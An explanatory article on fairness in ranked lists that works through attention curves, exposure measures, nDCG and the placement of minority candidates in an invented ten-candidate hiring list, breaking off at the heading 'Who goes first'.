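# Fair ranking under position-dependent attention: where minority and majority items are placed, and what it costs individuals

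## Ranked lists, attention and two meanings of fairness

Fair ranking is a branch of algorithmic fairness research that studies how the order of a list, such as search results, job candidates, products or news stories, divides readers' attention among the people and things on it. Readers start at the top and many stop early, so position can determine whether a candidate gets an interview, a product sells or a story finds an audience. Most of the founding papers appeared between 2017 and 2021. Until then, fairness researchers in computer science had mainly studied classification, in which a program puts each person into a class such as "offer the loan" or "refuse it".

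Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022) point out in their survey *Fairness in Ranking* that a classifier labels each person independently, whereas a place in a ranking is relative to everyone else's, so one person can move up only if another moves down. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) applies this to the software that employers use to sort applications. This software produces an ordered shortlist, and the candidates at the top get a disproportionate share of recruiters' attention whether or not they are hired.

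### Ten candidates

Suppose an employer advertises a job and a recruitment program returns ten candidates, A to J. E, H and J belong to a minority group, and the other seven belong to the majority. The program has given each candidate a relevance score for how well they fit the job. Sorting the candidates by this score alone produces the merit ranking, which is the list before anyone applies a fairness rule. The candidates are invented, and their scores are evenly spaced to keep the arithmetic simple.

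Each position in the list has an attention weight, the share of a reader's total attention that it gets. In the geometric model of attention, each position gets a fixed fraction, 1 − λ, of the weight of the position above it, where λ is the steepness. Position k therefore gets λ(1 − λ)^(k − 1), divided by the total over all ten positions so that the weights sum to 1. The table gives the weights for a patient reader (λ = 0.1), a hurried one (λ = 0.5) and one who hardly looks past the first name (λ = 0.9).

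| Position | Candidate | Group | Relevance | Weight, λ = 0.1 | Weight, λ = 0.5 | Weight, λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | majority | 0.95 | 15.4% | 50.0% | 90% |
| 2 | B | majority | 0.90 | 13.8% | 25.0% | 9% |
| 3 | C | majority | 0.85 | 12.4% | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| 4 | D | majority | 0.80 | 11.2% | 6.3% | 0.09% |
| 5 | E | minority | 0.75 | 10.1% | 3.1% | 0.009% |
| 6 | F | majority | 0.70 | 9.1% | 1.6% | under 0.001% |
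| 7 | G | majority | 0.65 | 8.2% | 0.8% | under 0.001% |
| 8 | H | minority | 0.60 | 7.3% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| 9 | I | majority | 0.55 | 6.6% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | J | minority | 0.50 | 5.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

The patient reader is not a fiction. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters view about 106 CVs per job on average, according to Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*

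A candidate's exposure is the attention they receive from the positions the system assigns them. In a single fixed list, exposure is the weight of the candidate's position. If the order varies from reader to reader, exposure is the average of that weight across readers. For example, when λ = 0.5, a candidate shown in position 1 to half the readers and in position 5 to the other half can expect 26.6% of the attention.

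*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) does the same for groups by taking the dot product of two lists, one recording who belongs to the group and the other holding the attention weights. In the example, the first list has a 1 for each position that a minority candidate holds and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying each entry by the weight for that position and adding the products gives the group attention share. The minority makes up 30% of the list, but under the merit ranking its attention share is 23.4% at λ = 0.1, 3.6% (3.1% + 0.4% + 0.1%) at λ = 0.5, and about 0.009% at λ = 0.9.

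When λ = 0.5, candidate A gets twice the attention of candidate B for a score that is 0.05 higher, a gap that relevance does not explain. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives a well-known example of the same problem. Three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 are ranked above three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, an average gap of 0.03. Attention falls gently, as 1/log(1 + position), and the paper reports that the women get 30% less exposure than the men. However, the paper's own weights average 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is about 45% less.

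Ordinary click records cannot show whether position matters in itself, because weaker candidates sit lower anyway. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a field experiment on a platform for one-off work shifts, reports that the chance of a user marking a recommendation as a favourite falls by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. But the experiment did not shuffle the order within the list, so that figure combines the effect of position with differences between the items. Better evidence comes from *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022), in which a company that connects customers with professionals randomised part of the order. The position effect was still large, but much smaller than the company's earlier, unshuffled data had suggested.

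### Ranking quality

Moving people around in a ranking to even out the attention they receive makes the list less useful to the reader. Singh and Joachims cite the Probability Ranking Principle, a guiding rule of search engines, which holds that sorting by relevance serves the reader best. As long as attention falls with position, putting the most relevant items where they get the most attention gives the highest total of relevance times attention. Any order that departs from relevance lowers this total, and researchers need a way to measure by how much.

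The usual measure of ranking quality is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It divides each candidate's relevance by log₂(position + 1), so that position 1 has full weight, position 2 has 63% and position 5 has 39%, and adds the results. For the merit ranking of the ten candidates, the sum is 3.543. Moving E from position 5 to the top pushes A, B, C and D down one place each and lowers the sum to 3.440. Dividing the new sum by the old one gives an nDCG of 0.971, so the move lowers ranking quality by about 3%.

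nDCG uses a fixed logarithmic discount that does not change with the steepness λ, so it greatly understates how much a reader who looks only at the first name loses from a bad first choice. It also stays high even for terrible lists when relevance varies little. Ranking the ten candidates in reverse order, with J first and A last, still gives an nDCG of 0.86.

Researchers also differ on what counts as the ideal list. Traditional search evaluation compares a ranking with relevance judgments made by people. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) instead compares the reordered list with the system's original one, assuming that the system's scores reflect the best order. An nDCG of 1 then means only that the fair list loses no quality according to those scores, so the measure is unreliable if the scores are wrong.

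### Which share is the fair share?

The table shows how much attention each candidate gets, but not how much each should get. Three common ways of deciding this give different numbers for the same ten people.

Attention parity requires that each group get attention in proportion to its numbers, so the minority, which is 30% of the list, should get 30% of the attention. Someone might want this because they distrust comparisons of scores across groups. Zehlike and colleagues describe a worldview from earlier work called "we are all equal", in which any gap between groups in measured merit comes from faulty measurement. They illustrate it with the SAT, the American university entrance test. In 2015 the average mathematics score was 428 for Black test-takers and 534 for white test-takers, a gap that commentators often trace to inequalities early in life. A program that ranks people by such scores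 carries those inequalities into the ranking.

Hiring practice also favours numerical comparisons. Some interviewees in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) said a fairness measure should take position in the list into account, and the paper suggests a measure that compares a ranked list with a group's share of the available candidates. Under the 80% rule, a rule of thumb in American regulators' guidelines, one group's selection rate should not fall below four fifths of another's. Kaya and Bogers caution that the rule may not carry over to Europe. It is quite demanding when applied by analogy to attention, since even at λ = 0.1 the average minority candidate in the merit ranking gets 71% as much attention as the average majority candidate.

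The weakness of attention parity is that it does not depend on relevance. Singh and Joachims found that, for their six applicants, requiring parity reduced DCG (the sum before normalisation) by less than half a per cent. But if the women's relevance were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the requirement would produce the same list, with nearly useless results in roughly every second place.

Giving attention in proportion to relevance avoids this. In the example the ten scores add up to 7.25, so A should get 13.1% of the attention (0.95 divided by 7.25), J 6.9%, and the three minority candidates together 25.5%. Biega and colleagues defend this target through equity, the idea from economics and psychology that people should receive in proportion to what they contribute. It appeals to people who trust the scores and object only to how a ranking magnifies small differences between them. Singh and Joachims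 apply the idea to groups by requiring every group to have the same ratio of average exposure to average relevance. They also propose a stricter variant that uses expected clicks instead of exposure.

How far the merit ranking misses this target depends almost entirely on how quickly the reader's attention falls down the list. At λ = 0.1, A gets 15.4% of the attention and J gets 5.9%, which is close to the target. At λ = 0.5, A gets half of the attention, nearly four times its due share.

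Equal attention would give each candidate 10%, whatever their score. Biega and colleagues consider this the right aim when people suspect a ranking of bias but cannot confidently correct it, and when a list answers no query but still needs an order, such as a list of election candidates on an information website. Equal attention for individuals also produces attention parity, since three people at 10% each receive 30% together. But attention parity does not guarantee equal attention for individuals, because the minority could receive its 30% with E getting almost all of it.

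All of this takes the ten candidates as given. If the program's operator had turned away half the qualified minority applicants before anyone ran a search, the list would still be 30% minority, and a reordering that hit 30% exactly would look perfectly fair. Sapiezynski and colleagues, who estimate a group's proper share from the list itself, acknowledge this limit with the example of a job site that refuses to add female software engineers to its database. There, the measure only tests how well the ranking represents the operator's distorted pool.

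Outside figures can sometimes provide a benchmark for a ranking. Certified nurses in the United States are about 9.5 to 1 female to male, which gives an obvious benchmark for a nurse search, but no such figure exists for Android developers in Greenville, Alabama, with three years' experience. Sapiezynski and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the database and the scoring first, for example by posting two CVs that differ only in gender and checking whether they appear next to each other. Ferrara (2026) stresses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a gap in representation does not prove bias, because a trait like gender may be correlated with something that legitimately matters for the job, such as education.

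### Groups and individuals

Attention parity is a form of group fairness because it compares totals or averages between groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced a rival idea for classifiers, individual fairness, which requires that similar individuals be treated similarly. The definition assumes a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and a randomised rule M that gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes. M is fair if the distributions for any x and y differ by at most d(x, y). For rankings, the natural translation is that candidates of similar relevance should get similar exposure.

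Dwork and colleagues objected to relying on group totals. They had heard that some firms passed audits by interviewing enough minority candidates while taking little care to invite the best ones, who might have competed well. The same thing can happen in a ranking. Moving J to position 5 and E to position 10 leaves the group's share of attention unchanged at every λ, although E is a much stronger candidate.

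The literature sometimes overstates how clearly fairness to individuals leads to fairness to groups. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) treats it as known that individual fairness leads to group fairness and not the other way round. Biega and colleagues show that individual fairness does lead to group fairness under their own target, since if each person's attention is proportional to relevance, so is each group's. But under that target the minority in the example gets 25.5% of the attention, not 30%.

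Dwork and colleagues proved that a rule treating similar people similarly can favour one group by at most the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average shift that would make one group match the other. If distance is the difference in relevance, this limit is about 0.155 for the ten candidates. A rule could therefore be individually fair and still give the majority a 15 percentage point higher chance of an interview.

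Giving the minority its proportional share means placing some of its members above majority candidates with better scores, while ranking strictly by score leaves the group below that share. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured a related gap for the people who receive recommendations rather than the items listed. With a film-rating dataset and the best-performing model, inequality in recommendation quality was 0.13 between groups of users and 0.71 between individual users on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality.

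Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the conflict comes from applying fairness measures bluntly, without asking where the unfairness in a given case arises, and not from the principles themselves. This is partly right, because what individual fairness requires depends on who counts as similar. If the program underrates minority candidates by 0.10, E belongs level with C, and individual fairness requires moving E up. Dwork and colleagues allow for this when they suggest adjusting the distances so that one of the strongest members of a disadvantaged group counts as similar to one of the strongest members of the other group. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) shows that the compatibility of individual fairness with parity also depends on the technical definition, in particular on whether corrections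 may openly use group membership.

Biega and colleagues observe that a single list can rarely give people attention in line with their relevance, because two equally good candidates cannot share a position. One must come first, and when λ = 0.5 that candidate gets twice as much attention as the next. This problem would remain even if everybody trusted the scores, and it has nothing to do with groups.

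## How attention falls with position, and how steeply

The difference in exposure between two equally good candidates depends on how steeply attention falls with position, so every calculation about fair placement relies on an attention curve, which assigns an attention weight to each position. Fair-ranking papers use different curves, many of them taken from older search-engine research, which used them to score the quality of results.

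### The curves in use

The geometric weights describe a reader who starts at the top and, after each item, gives up with probability λ. In a list of n items, position k gets the chance of stopping there, divided by the chance of stopping anywhere in the list:

w(k) = λ(1 − λ)^(k − 1) / (1 − (1 − λ)^n)

In a long list such a reader sees about 1/λ items on average, so λ can be estimated from the average number of items viewed. Sapiezynski and colleagues give a hypothetical study in which 16 users view 27 results on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 33. λ then lies between 1/33 and 1/21, or 0.03 and 0.048. (The paper prints 0.47 for the upper end, a slip that would imply viewing only about two results on average.) The Jobindex recruiters, who view about 106 CVs per job, would have a λ near 0.01 if they read this way.

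Other papers write the same curve with a patience parameter γ, the probability of reading on, so γ = 1 − λ. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) gives each item an exposure of γ^(rank − 1) and does not divide by the total. The notation can mislead, because the table of curves compiled in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2020) uses γ for the probability of stopping in one row and the probability of continuing in another, although both rows describe a geometric decline.

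The logarithmic curve is the nDCG discount, 1/log₂(k + 1), divided by its sum over the list. It has no parameter to set, and the division cancels the base of the logarithm. Raj and Ekstrand's table has a variant, 1/log₂(max(k, 2)), which gives positions 1 and 2 the same weight, 19% each in a list of ten.

Sapiezynski and colleagues mention two further candidates with longer tails than the geometric curve. In the log-series model, w(k) is proportional to p^k / k for some p between 0 and 1. Position 2 always gets less than half the weight of position 1, but further down each position keeps nearly a fraction p of the one above. A truncated Pareto curve falls even more slowly at the bottom. One way to write it, with a constant a above 0, is

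w(k) = (k^(−a) − (k + 1)^(−a)) / (1 − (n + 1)^(−a))

The table gives the weights for a list of ten. The values p = 0.9 and a = 1 are only illustrations.

| Position | Geometric, λ = 0.1 | Geometric, λ = 0.5 | Geometric, λ = 0.9 | Logarithmic | Log-series, p = 0.9 | Pareto, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 50.0% | 90% | 22.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 25.0% | 9% | 13.9% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
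| 5 | 10.1% | 3.1% | 0.009% | 8.5% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |

In a list this short, the logarithmic curve is close to the patient reader's except at the first position. The Pareto curve starts close to the hurried reader's but gives position 10 ten times as much attention.

As λ approaches 1, only the first position counts. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues note in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) that Zehlike and Castillo's method for training fair rankers considers only the top position, and they see no obvious way to extend it to lower positions.

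All of these weights depend on position alone. In the cascade model they also depend on what stands higher up, because the reader stops once an item satisfies them. If φ is the chance that an item satisfies the reader and γ is the reader's patience, the exposure of the item at position k is

γ^(k − 1) × (1 − φ₁) × (1 − φ₂) × … × (1 − φₖ₋₁)

Suppose γ = 1, and φ is 0.5 for a good item and 0 for a useless one. An item in position 4 has an exposure of 0.125 if the three items above it are good and 1 if they are useless. If every item is good, the cascade model gives the geometric curve with λ = 0.5.

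The cascade model suits someone looking up a fact, who needs only one good answer. It is less suited to a recruiter with five interviews to fill, who has no reason to stop reading after a strong first candidate. It is also harder to work with because the attention weights depend on the order of the candidates, so moving one candidate changes the exposure of everyone below.

### The dispute over the logarithmic curve

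Sapiezynski and colleagues object that the logarithmic curve hardly falls lower down the list. In a list of 100 results, the last seven together get more weight than the first. In a list of 1,000, the last ten together get roughly the same weight as the first. They also object that the curve has no parameter to adjust it to different settings, although people scroll much further through a social media feed than through a page of search results.

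In a list of 100, the logarithmic curve gives the first ten positions only 22% of the attention, while the geometric curve with λ = 0.1 gives them 65%. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite an estimate that the first page of Google results receives about 90% of clicks, and the first result about 30%. The logarithmic curve falls far short of both figures. The geometric curve can match either one, but not both at once. Giving the first result 30% requires λ of about 0.3, which would give the first ten 97%, while giving the first ten 90% requires λ of about 0.2.

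Fairness researchers have not settled on one curve. In Raj and Ekstrand's comparison, Singh and Joachims use logarithmic weights, Biega and colleagues and Sapiezynski and colleagues use geometric weights, and Diaz and colleagues use either a geometric or a cascade model. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2026) trains rankers for several goals, including fairness of exposure, and still uses a logarithmic curve for all of them, the nDCG discount over the top ten positions.

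Part of the reason is probably practical, since the two public datasets in that paper contain queries, documents and experts' relevance labels, but no data on readers' behavior to fit a curve to. The nDCG weights also let researchers measure fairness and ranking quality on the same scale. Counting only the top ten removes the long tail that Sapiezynski and colleagues criticize, but the curve is still flat. In a list of ten, the last four positions together get more weight (27%) than the first (22%).

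### How researchers measure the curve

Eye tracking comes closest to observing attention directly. A camera records where a person's gaze rests, and researchers count how often it rests on each result. *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements* (2025) contains these recordings for Google result pages. For 2,776 searches from this dataset, *AllSERP* (Edmonds, 2026) identifies which result, advert or box lay under each glance and click.

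People looked at 99.7% of the advert carousels at the top of the page, but the carousels received only 10% of the clicks. They looked at 44% of the "People also ask" boxes and clicked on them only twice in the whole dataset. Edmonds warns that people looked at the carousels so often partly because they are large and always visible without scrolling.

Eye tracking can also overstate how much serious consideration an item gets. *AdSight* (2025), which predicts attention to adverts from mouse movements, cites earlier work finding that people do not read almost half of the results they look at, because they first skim the page to see its layout. Eye tracking is expensive too, and Sapiezynski and colleagues doubt that attention curves from Google apply to other sites, such as a CV search engine.

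Clicks are easy to record, but companies usually don't share the data. Click records also mix the effects of position and relevance. In the standard position-based model, the probability of a click is p_k × relevance, where p_k is the probability that the reader examines position k. If the fifth result gets a fifth of the first result's clicks, readers may have examined it a fifth as often, or they may have examined both equally and found it a fifth as relevant.

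Measured click rates also depend on what counts as a position. When Edmonds numbered only the ordinary, unpaid results, people clicked the first one 37.4% of the time. When Edmonds numbered everything in the main column, including adverts, people clicked the first slot 18.5% of the time and the second 23.3%. None of the curves in the table can reproduce that rise, because all of them fall from the first position onwards.

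Swap experiments separate the effect of attention on clicks from the effect of relevance. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) reports a seven-day swap experiment on a live search engine for scientific articles. Before showing each list, the system exchanged the top result with the result at a random rank from 1 to 21. The formerly top result is, on average, equally relevant wherever it lands. If it gets 40% as many clicks at rank 6 as at rank 1, for example, readers examine rank 6 about 40% as often.

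Examination fell with rank, to a low of about 0.12 relative to the top. At rank 21, the geometric curve with λ = 0.1 gives a value close to this, the logarithmic curve gives 0.22, and the geometric curve with λ = 0.5 gives about one in a million. So on this search engine the logarithmic curve was too flat, but a steep geometric curve would have been far worse. Joachims and colleagues smoothed their noisy estimates by blending them with ordinary click rates, which also reflect relevance. If less relevant results ranked lower, as one would expect, this blending made the published curve steeper than the true one.

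Swaps make results worse for users in the experiment, especially when a result from far down the list appears at the top. In *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018) avoid swaps by using the tests in which companies often compare several ranking programs, assigning users to them at random. If one program puts a document in position 2 and another puts it in position 5, which position a given user sees is random, just as in a swap. The researchers collect all such pairs and fit the examination curve that best explains the clicks.

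They tried this on a full-text search engine for scientific papers, with about 53,000 queries, and on Google Drive's search box, with 877,689. In both cases the result came close to that of a swap experiment. On Google Drive, raw click rates gave the worst estimate of the methods they compared, which fits the marketplace experiment described earlier.

Outside auditors cannot use this method, because only the operator can assign users to programs. It is weakest at the bottom of the list, where clicks are rare, so it is poorly suited to settling the dispute over the logarithmic curve, which is mostly about the bottom of long lists. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, the error also rose sharply as the curve became steeper.

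The position-based model also leaves out users' trust in the ranking. Joachims and colleagues mention that people may judge a result more favourably because it is at the top, and a swap experiment counts these extra clicks as extra attention. The difference between trust and attention may not matter much to a job candidate, since a recruiter's trust in the ranking leads to interviews just as attention does.

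Finally, a single curve may not describe any individual reader. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) points out that comparing click rates across positions yields only an average over contexts, such as kinds of query or user. Suppose half the readers of the ten candidates have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.5. On average, position 2 gets 59% of the attention of position 1, while position 10 gets 89% of the attention of position 9. No geometric curve can match this average, because a geometric curve falls by the same proportion at every position. Real data with a long tail may therefore come from a mixture of patient and hurried readers.

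### Page breaks and grids

Many lists are split into pages. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite studies in which the last result on a page got more clicks than the one before it, and in which attention dropped disproportionately at each new page. A smoothly falling curve can't represent either effect. With λ = 0.1, position 11 gets 90% of the attention of position 10. If position 11 is on a second page that only half the readers open, it gets 45%.

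For very short lists, Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest giving all positions equal weight, citing the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven objects in working memory. Every short list then meets attention parity, whatever its order. Miller's finding is weak support for equal weights, because it concerns how many items people can remember, not how many they choose to read.

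Streaming services, image search and online shops often show items in a grid. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) reviews eye-tracking studies of such pages. Some found that the gaze follows an F shape, starting at the top left, and others found a preference for the middle. Attention falls more slowly than in a column, and people sometimes skip whole rows. Treating the grid as one long list and applying an ordinary attention curve can therefore give the wrong exposures.

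They adapt the geometric curve in two ways. In one version, the reader skips each row with some probability, so an item further down can get attention even if the reader never looked at the row above. In the other, attention falls by a constant factor from item to item but gets a boost at the start of each new row. With their default settings, an item gets half the attention of the item to its left, but the first item of a row gets 95% as much as the last item of the row above. Neither version includes the preference for the middle, which they leave to future work.

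In Edmonds's data, the cards in four-card advert carousels took 28.9%, 22.0%, 22.0% and 27.0% of the clicks from left to right. With only 159 clicks, this could easily be an even split, and it does not look like attention halving from card to card.

Attention also depends on the screen. When a page moves from a laptop to a phone, some systems re-wrap the grid, so that items which no longer fit move to the next row. Others truncate it and drop the columns on the right that don't fit. Suppose the ten candidates appear in merit order in two rows of five, with A to E above F to J. On a phone with room for two columns, truncation leaves only A, B, F and G. All three minority candidates disappear, so their group's attention share is zero under any attention curve.

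### AI summaries and AI readers

In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, at the top of many result pages. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that people clicked on results less often when a summary appeared, even after allowing for the type of query. Saharsh Agarwal (2026) tested the effect with a browser extension that removed the summaries for randomly chosen users. The summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results but did not change clicks on adverts.

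A steeper attention curve is plausible for human readers but unproven, because neither study breaks its clicks down by position. If every ordinary result lost the same fraction of its clicks, the attention weights would not change, because they are normalised to sum to 1. Counting the summary as position 1 might well produce a steeper curve, but that is the same counting problem as with the adverts. Edmonds measures by position, but on pages saved in 2022 and 2023, before the summaries existed.

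AI agents now read ranked lists too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how often three shopping agents would pick a given product from a list of eight identical products. Position alone changed the selection rate drastically.

*CITECHOICE* (2026) reports a weaker effect for agents that search the web and cite sources. It swapped pairs of results in lists of five. Moving a page up into the first slot raised its chance of being cited by 16 percentage points, while moving one up into the second, third or fourth slot changed it by −4.4, +6.0 and 0 points, respectively. These subgroups were small, and the effect of position was near zero in a confirmation test on 56 held-out pairs. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) finds that position had little influence on most of the AI models it tested and more on people who chose from lists in random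 order.

The results probably differ because the models and tasks differ. A language model receives a short list all at once, with no scrolling to cause fatigue, and nothing about the format requires attention to fall with position. The geometric curve with λ near 0 is the closest match for an agent whose choices barely depend on order. The three minority candidates would then get about 30% of its attention in any order.

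## Where minority items must go in a single list

With a fixed attention curve, a list with m minority items out of n achieves attention parity when those m items occupy positions whose weights add up to m/n. For the ten candidates, the three minority candidates need positions that together carry 30% of the attention. Relevance only determines which minority candidate gets which of the three positions.

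In a list of ten, a program can try every choice of positions, add up the weights for each, and keep the choice whose total is closest to the target. There are 120 ways to choose three positions out of ten and 252 ways to choose five. This search becomes impractical for long lists, because there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 positions out of 100.

The general problem is a version of subset-sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a given target. When the target is half the total, the problem is called Partition. *Ranking with Partitioning* (2026) relies on Partition being NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast on every case. The ranking problem is still NP-hard when the number of minority positions is specified. To split a set of n numbers, one could treat them as attention weights and add n positions with weight zero. Finding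 n positions that carry half the attention would then solve the Partition problem.

That hardness is mostly theoretical here, because an approximate share is enough. A program can round each weight to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point and go down the list once, recording which totals it can reach with one minority item, two, and so on. For 30 minority items in a list of 100, this takes at most 30 million small steps, and the rounding shifts the result by at most 0.15 percentage points.

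### Four example lists

Sapiezynski and colleagues use four lists of ten, which they describe as best attempts at parity, to show how the steepness of the attention curve changes where minority items must go. Two lists have one minority item and nine majority items, and two have five of each. They calculated one list of each kind for λ = 0.1 and one for λ = 0.5. (The labels for the two kinds are 1:9 and 5:5 in the chart but 1:10 and 5:10 in the text.)

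The single minority item moves up as attention drops more steeply down the list. With five items from each group, the two groups are well mixed at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.5, one class A item comes first, followed by all five class B items, because the first position alone gives class A about half the attention.

The paper gives neither a formula for these positions nor the search method used to find them. The calculations below start from the geometric weights and extend the comparison to λ = 0.9 and to a minority of three items.

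### One minority item in ten

A single minority item should go where the weight is closest to its share s. Setting the geometric weight equal to s and solving for k gives

k = 1 + ln(s × (1 − (1 − λ)^n) / λ) / ln(1 − λ)

The result is rarely a whole number, so the item goes to one of the two neighbouring positions. The table shows this for a single minority item, which should get 10% of the attention in a list of 10 and 1% in a list of 100.

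| Steepness | List of 10: k | Best position | Attention | List of 100: k | Best position | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 5.07 | 5 | 10.1% | 22.85 | 23 | 0.98% |
| λ = 0.5 | 3.32 | 3 | 12.5% | 6.64 | 7 | 0.78% |
| λ = 0.9 | 1.95 | 2 | 9.0% | 2.95 | 3 | 0.90% |

Ordinary rounding can pick the wrong neighbour because the weights fall along a curve. At λ = 0.5, the switch from position 3 to position 4 comes at k = 3.42, not at 3.5. Comparing both neighbours' weights with the target avoids this error.

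When attention is almost flat, the formula puts the item in the middle of the list, at position 5.5 for a list of ten. Every position then gets close to 10% of the attention, so the choice hardly matters. As λ grows, the item moves up, but it never rises above position 2. Position 2 gets almost 10% of the attention at λ = 0.89, but 1% at λ = 0.99. The only position with more attention is then the first, which gets 99%.

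In a list of 100, changing λ from 0.1 to 0.5 moves the item by 16 positions. Long lists are therefore harder to plan for patient readers than for impatient ones. The item's fair position also depends more on an accurate λ when readers are patient, because it moves towards the middle as λ approaches 0.

### Three in ten

At λ = 0.5, the best positions for the three minority candidates are 2, 5 and 6, which receive 25.0%, 3.1% and 1.6% of the attention, or 29.7% in total. The next best choice, positions 2, 5 and 7, gives 28.9%, so only one of the 120 choices comes within a percentage point of the target.

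At λ = 0.1, 20 of the 120 choices do. Positions 1, 7 and 9 come closest, with 30.1%. Positions 2, 5 and 10 give 29.8%, and positions 3, 5 and 8 give 29.9%. These three choices treat the top of the list very differently, with the first minority candidate in position 1, 2 or 3.

A tenth of a percentage point of attention is no reason to prefer one of them, particularly since nobody knows λ that precisely. Ranking quality is a better tie-breaker. The table fills in the candidates, with each group in order of relevance.

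| Steepness | Minority positions | Minority's attention | Order of candidates | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 1, 7, 9 | 30.1% | E A B C D F H G J I | 0.971 |
| λ = 0.1 | 2, 5, 10 | 29.8% | A E B C H D F G I J | 0.989 |
| λ = 0.1 | 3, 5, 8 | 29.9% | A B E C H D F J G I | 0.994 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2, 5, 6 | 29.7% | A E B C H J D F G I | 0.986 |

For a patient reader, the list that starts with A and B is the obvious choice. It moves E up two places, H up three and J up two, and loses 0.6% of ranking quality. For a hurried reader, there is much less freedom in placing items, and E alone gets 25.0 of the minority's 29.7 percentage points.

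At λ = 0.9, none of the 120 choices of positions gives the minority group close to a fair share of attention. If a minority candidate is first, the group gets at least 90%. Otherwise, the most it can get is just under 10%, by taking positions 2, 3 and 4. The share those three positions carry falls quickly as λ rises, from 29.2% at λ = 0.7, which is nearly fair, to 19.8% at λ = 0.8.

### Staying close to the merit ranking

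Picking the positions first and checking ranking quality afterwards works for short lists. An alternative is to set a minimum for fairness and then look for the list that changes the merit ranking least. *Fairer Together* (Cachel and Rundensteiner, 2023) does this for rankings that combine the preferences of several voters, such as members of a hiring panel. The paper uses the exposure ratio as its fairness measure, with logarithmic weights. This ratio is the average exposure in the worst-off group divided by the average in the best-off group.

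The exact method, EPIK, is an integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for each pair of candidates, recording which one ranks higher. It searches for the list that matches the voters' rankings on as many pairs as possible while keeping the exposure ratio above a chosen minimum. When the merit ranking is the only input ranking, this means reversing as few of its pairs as possible.

For the ten candidates, the merit ranking has an exposure ratio of 0.65 under logarithmic weights. Suppose the minimum is 0.8, in line with the 80% rule. The change that meets it with the fewest reversed pairs is to move E from position 5 to position 2. This reverses three pairs (E with B, C and D) and raises the ratio to 0.87, while H and J stay where they were. The minority's attention share rises from 21.8% to 27.2%, but the list still falls short of parity. Placing the minority at positions 2, 4 and 9 would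 raise its share to 30.0%.

Cachel and Rundensteiner also offer EPIRA, a faster method that starts from a finished ranking and swaps candidates until the ratio is high enough. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) applied this kind of swapping to a merit ranking with a minimum ratio of 0.95 and reached average ratios of 0.96 to 0.97 over 100 runs. So a single list can get very close to equal average exposure under favourable conditions.

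How much a small shortfall matters depends on the score. Raj and Ekstrand named Sapiezynski and colleagues' measure Attention-Weighted Rank Fairness (AWRF). It compares each group's share of attention with a target, and the user chooses how to measure the distance between them. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) describes a shared test for search programs that used AWRF to score single lists of Wikipedia articles. The test defined AWRF as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and multiplied the result by nDCG. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) uses the same score to compare search programs.

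This score can reward leaving an unfair list alone. For the ten candidates with logarithmic weights and a target of 30%, the merit ranking gives the minority 21.8%, but its divergence from the target is only 0.006, so it scores 0.994. The list with the minority in positions 2, 4 and 9 has almost no divergence, but its nDCG, and therefore its score, is 0.986. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a gap of eight percentage points lowers the score less than the reordering that would close it. A common variant takes the square root of the divergence, which lowers the merit ranking's score to 0.92, well below that of the parity list. A reported score of 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the evaluators used.

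### Who goes first

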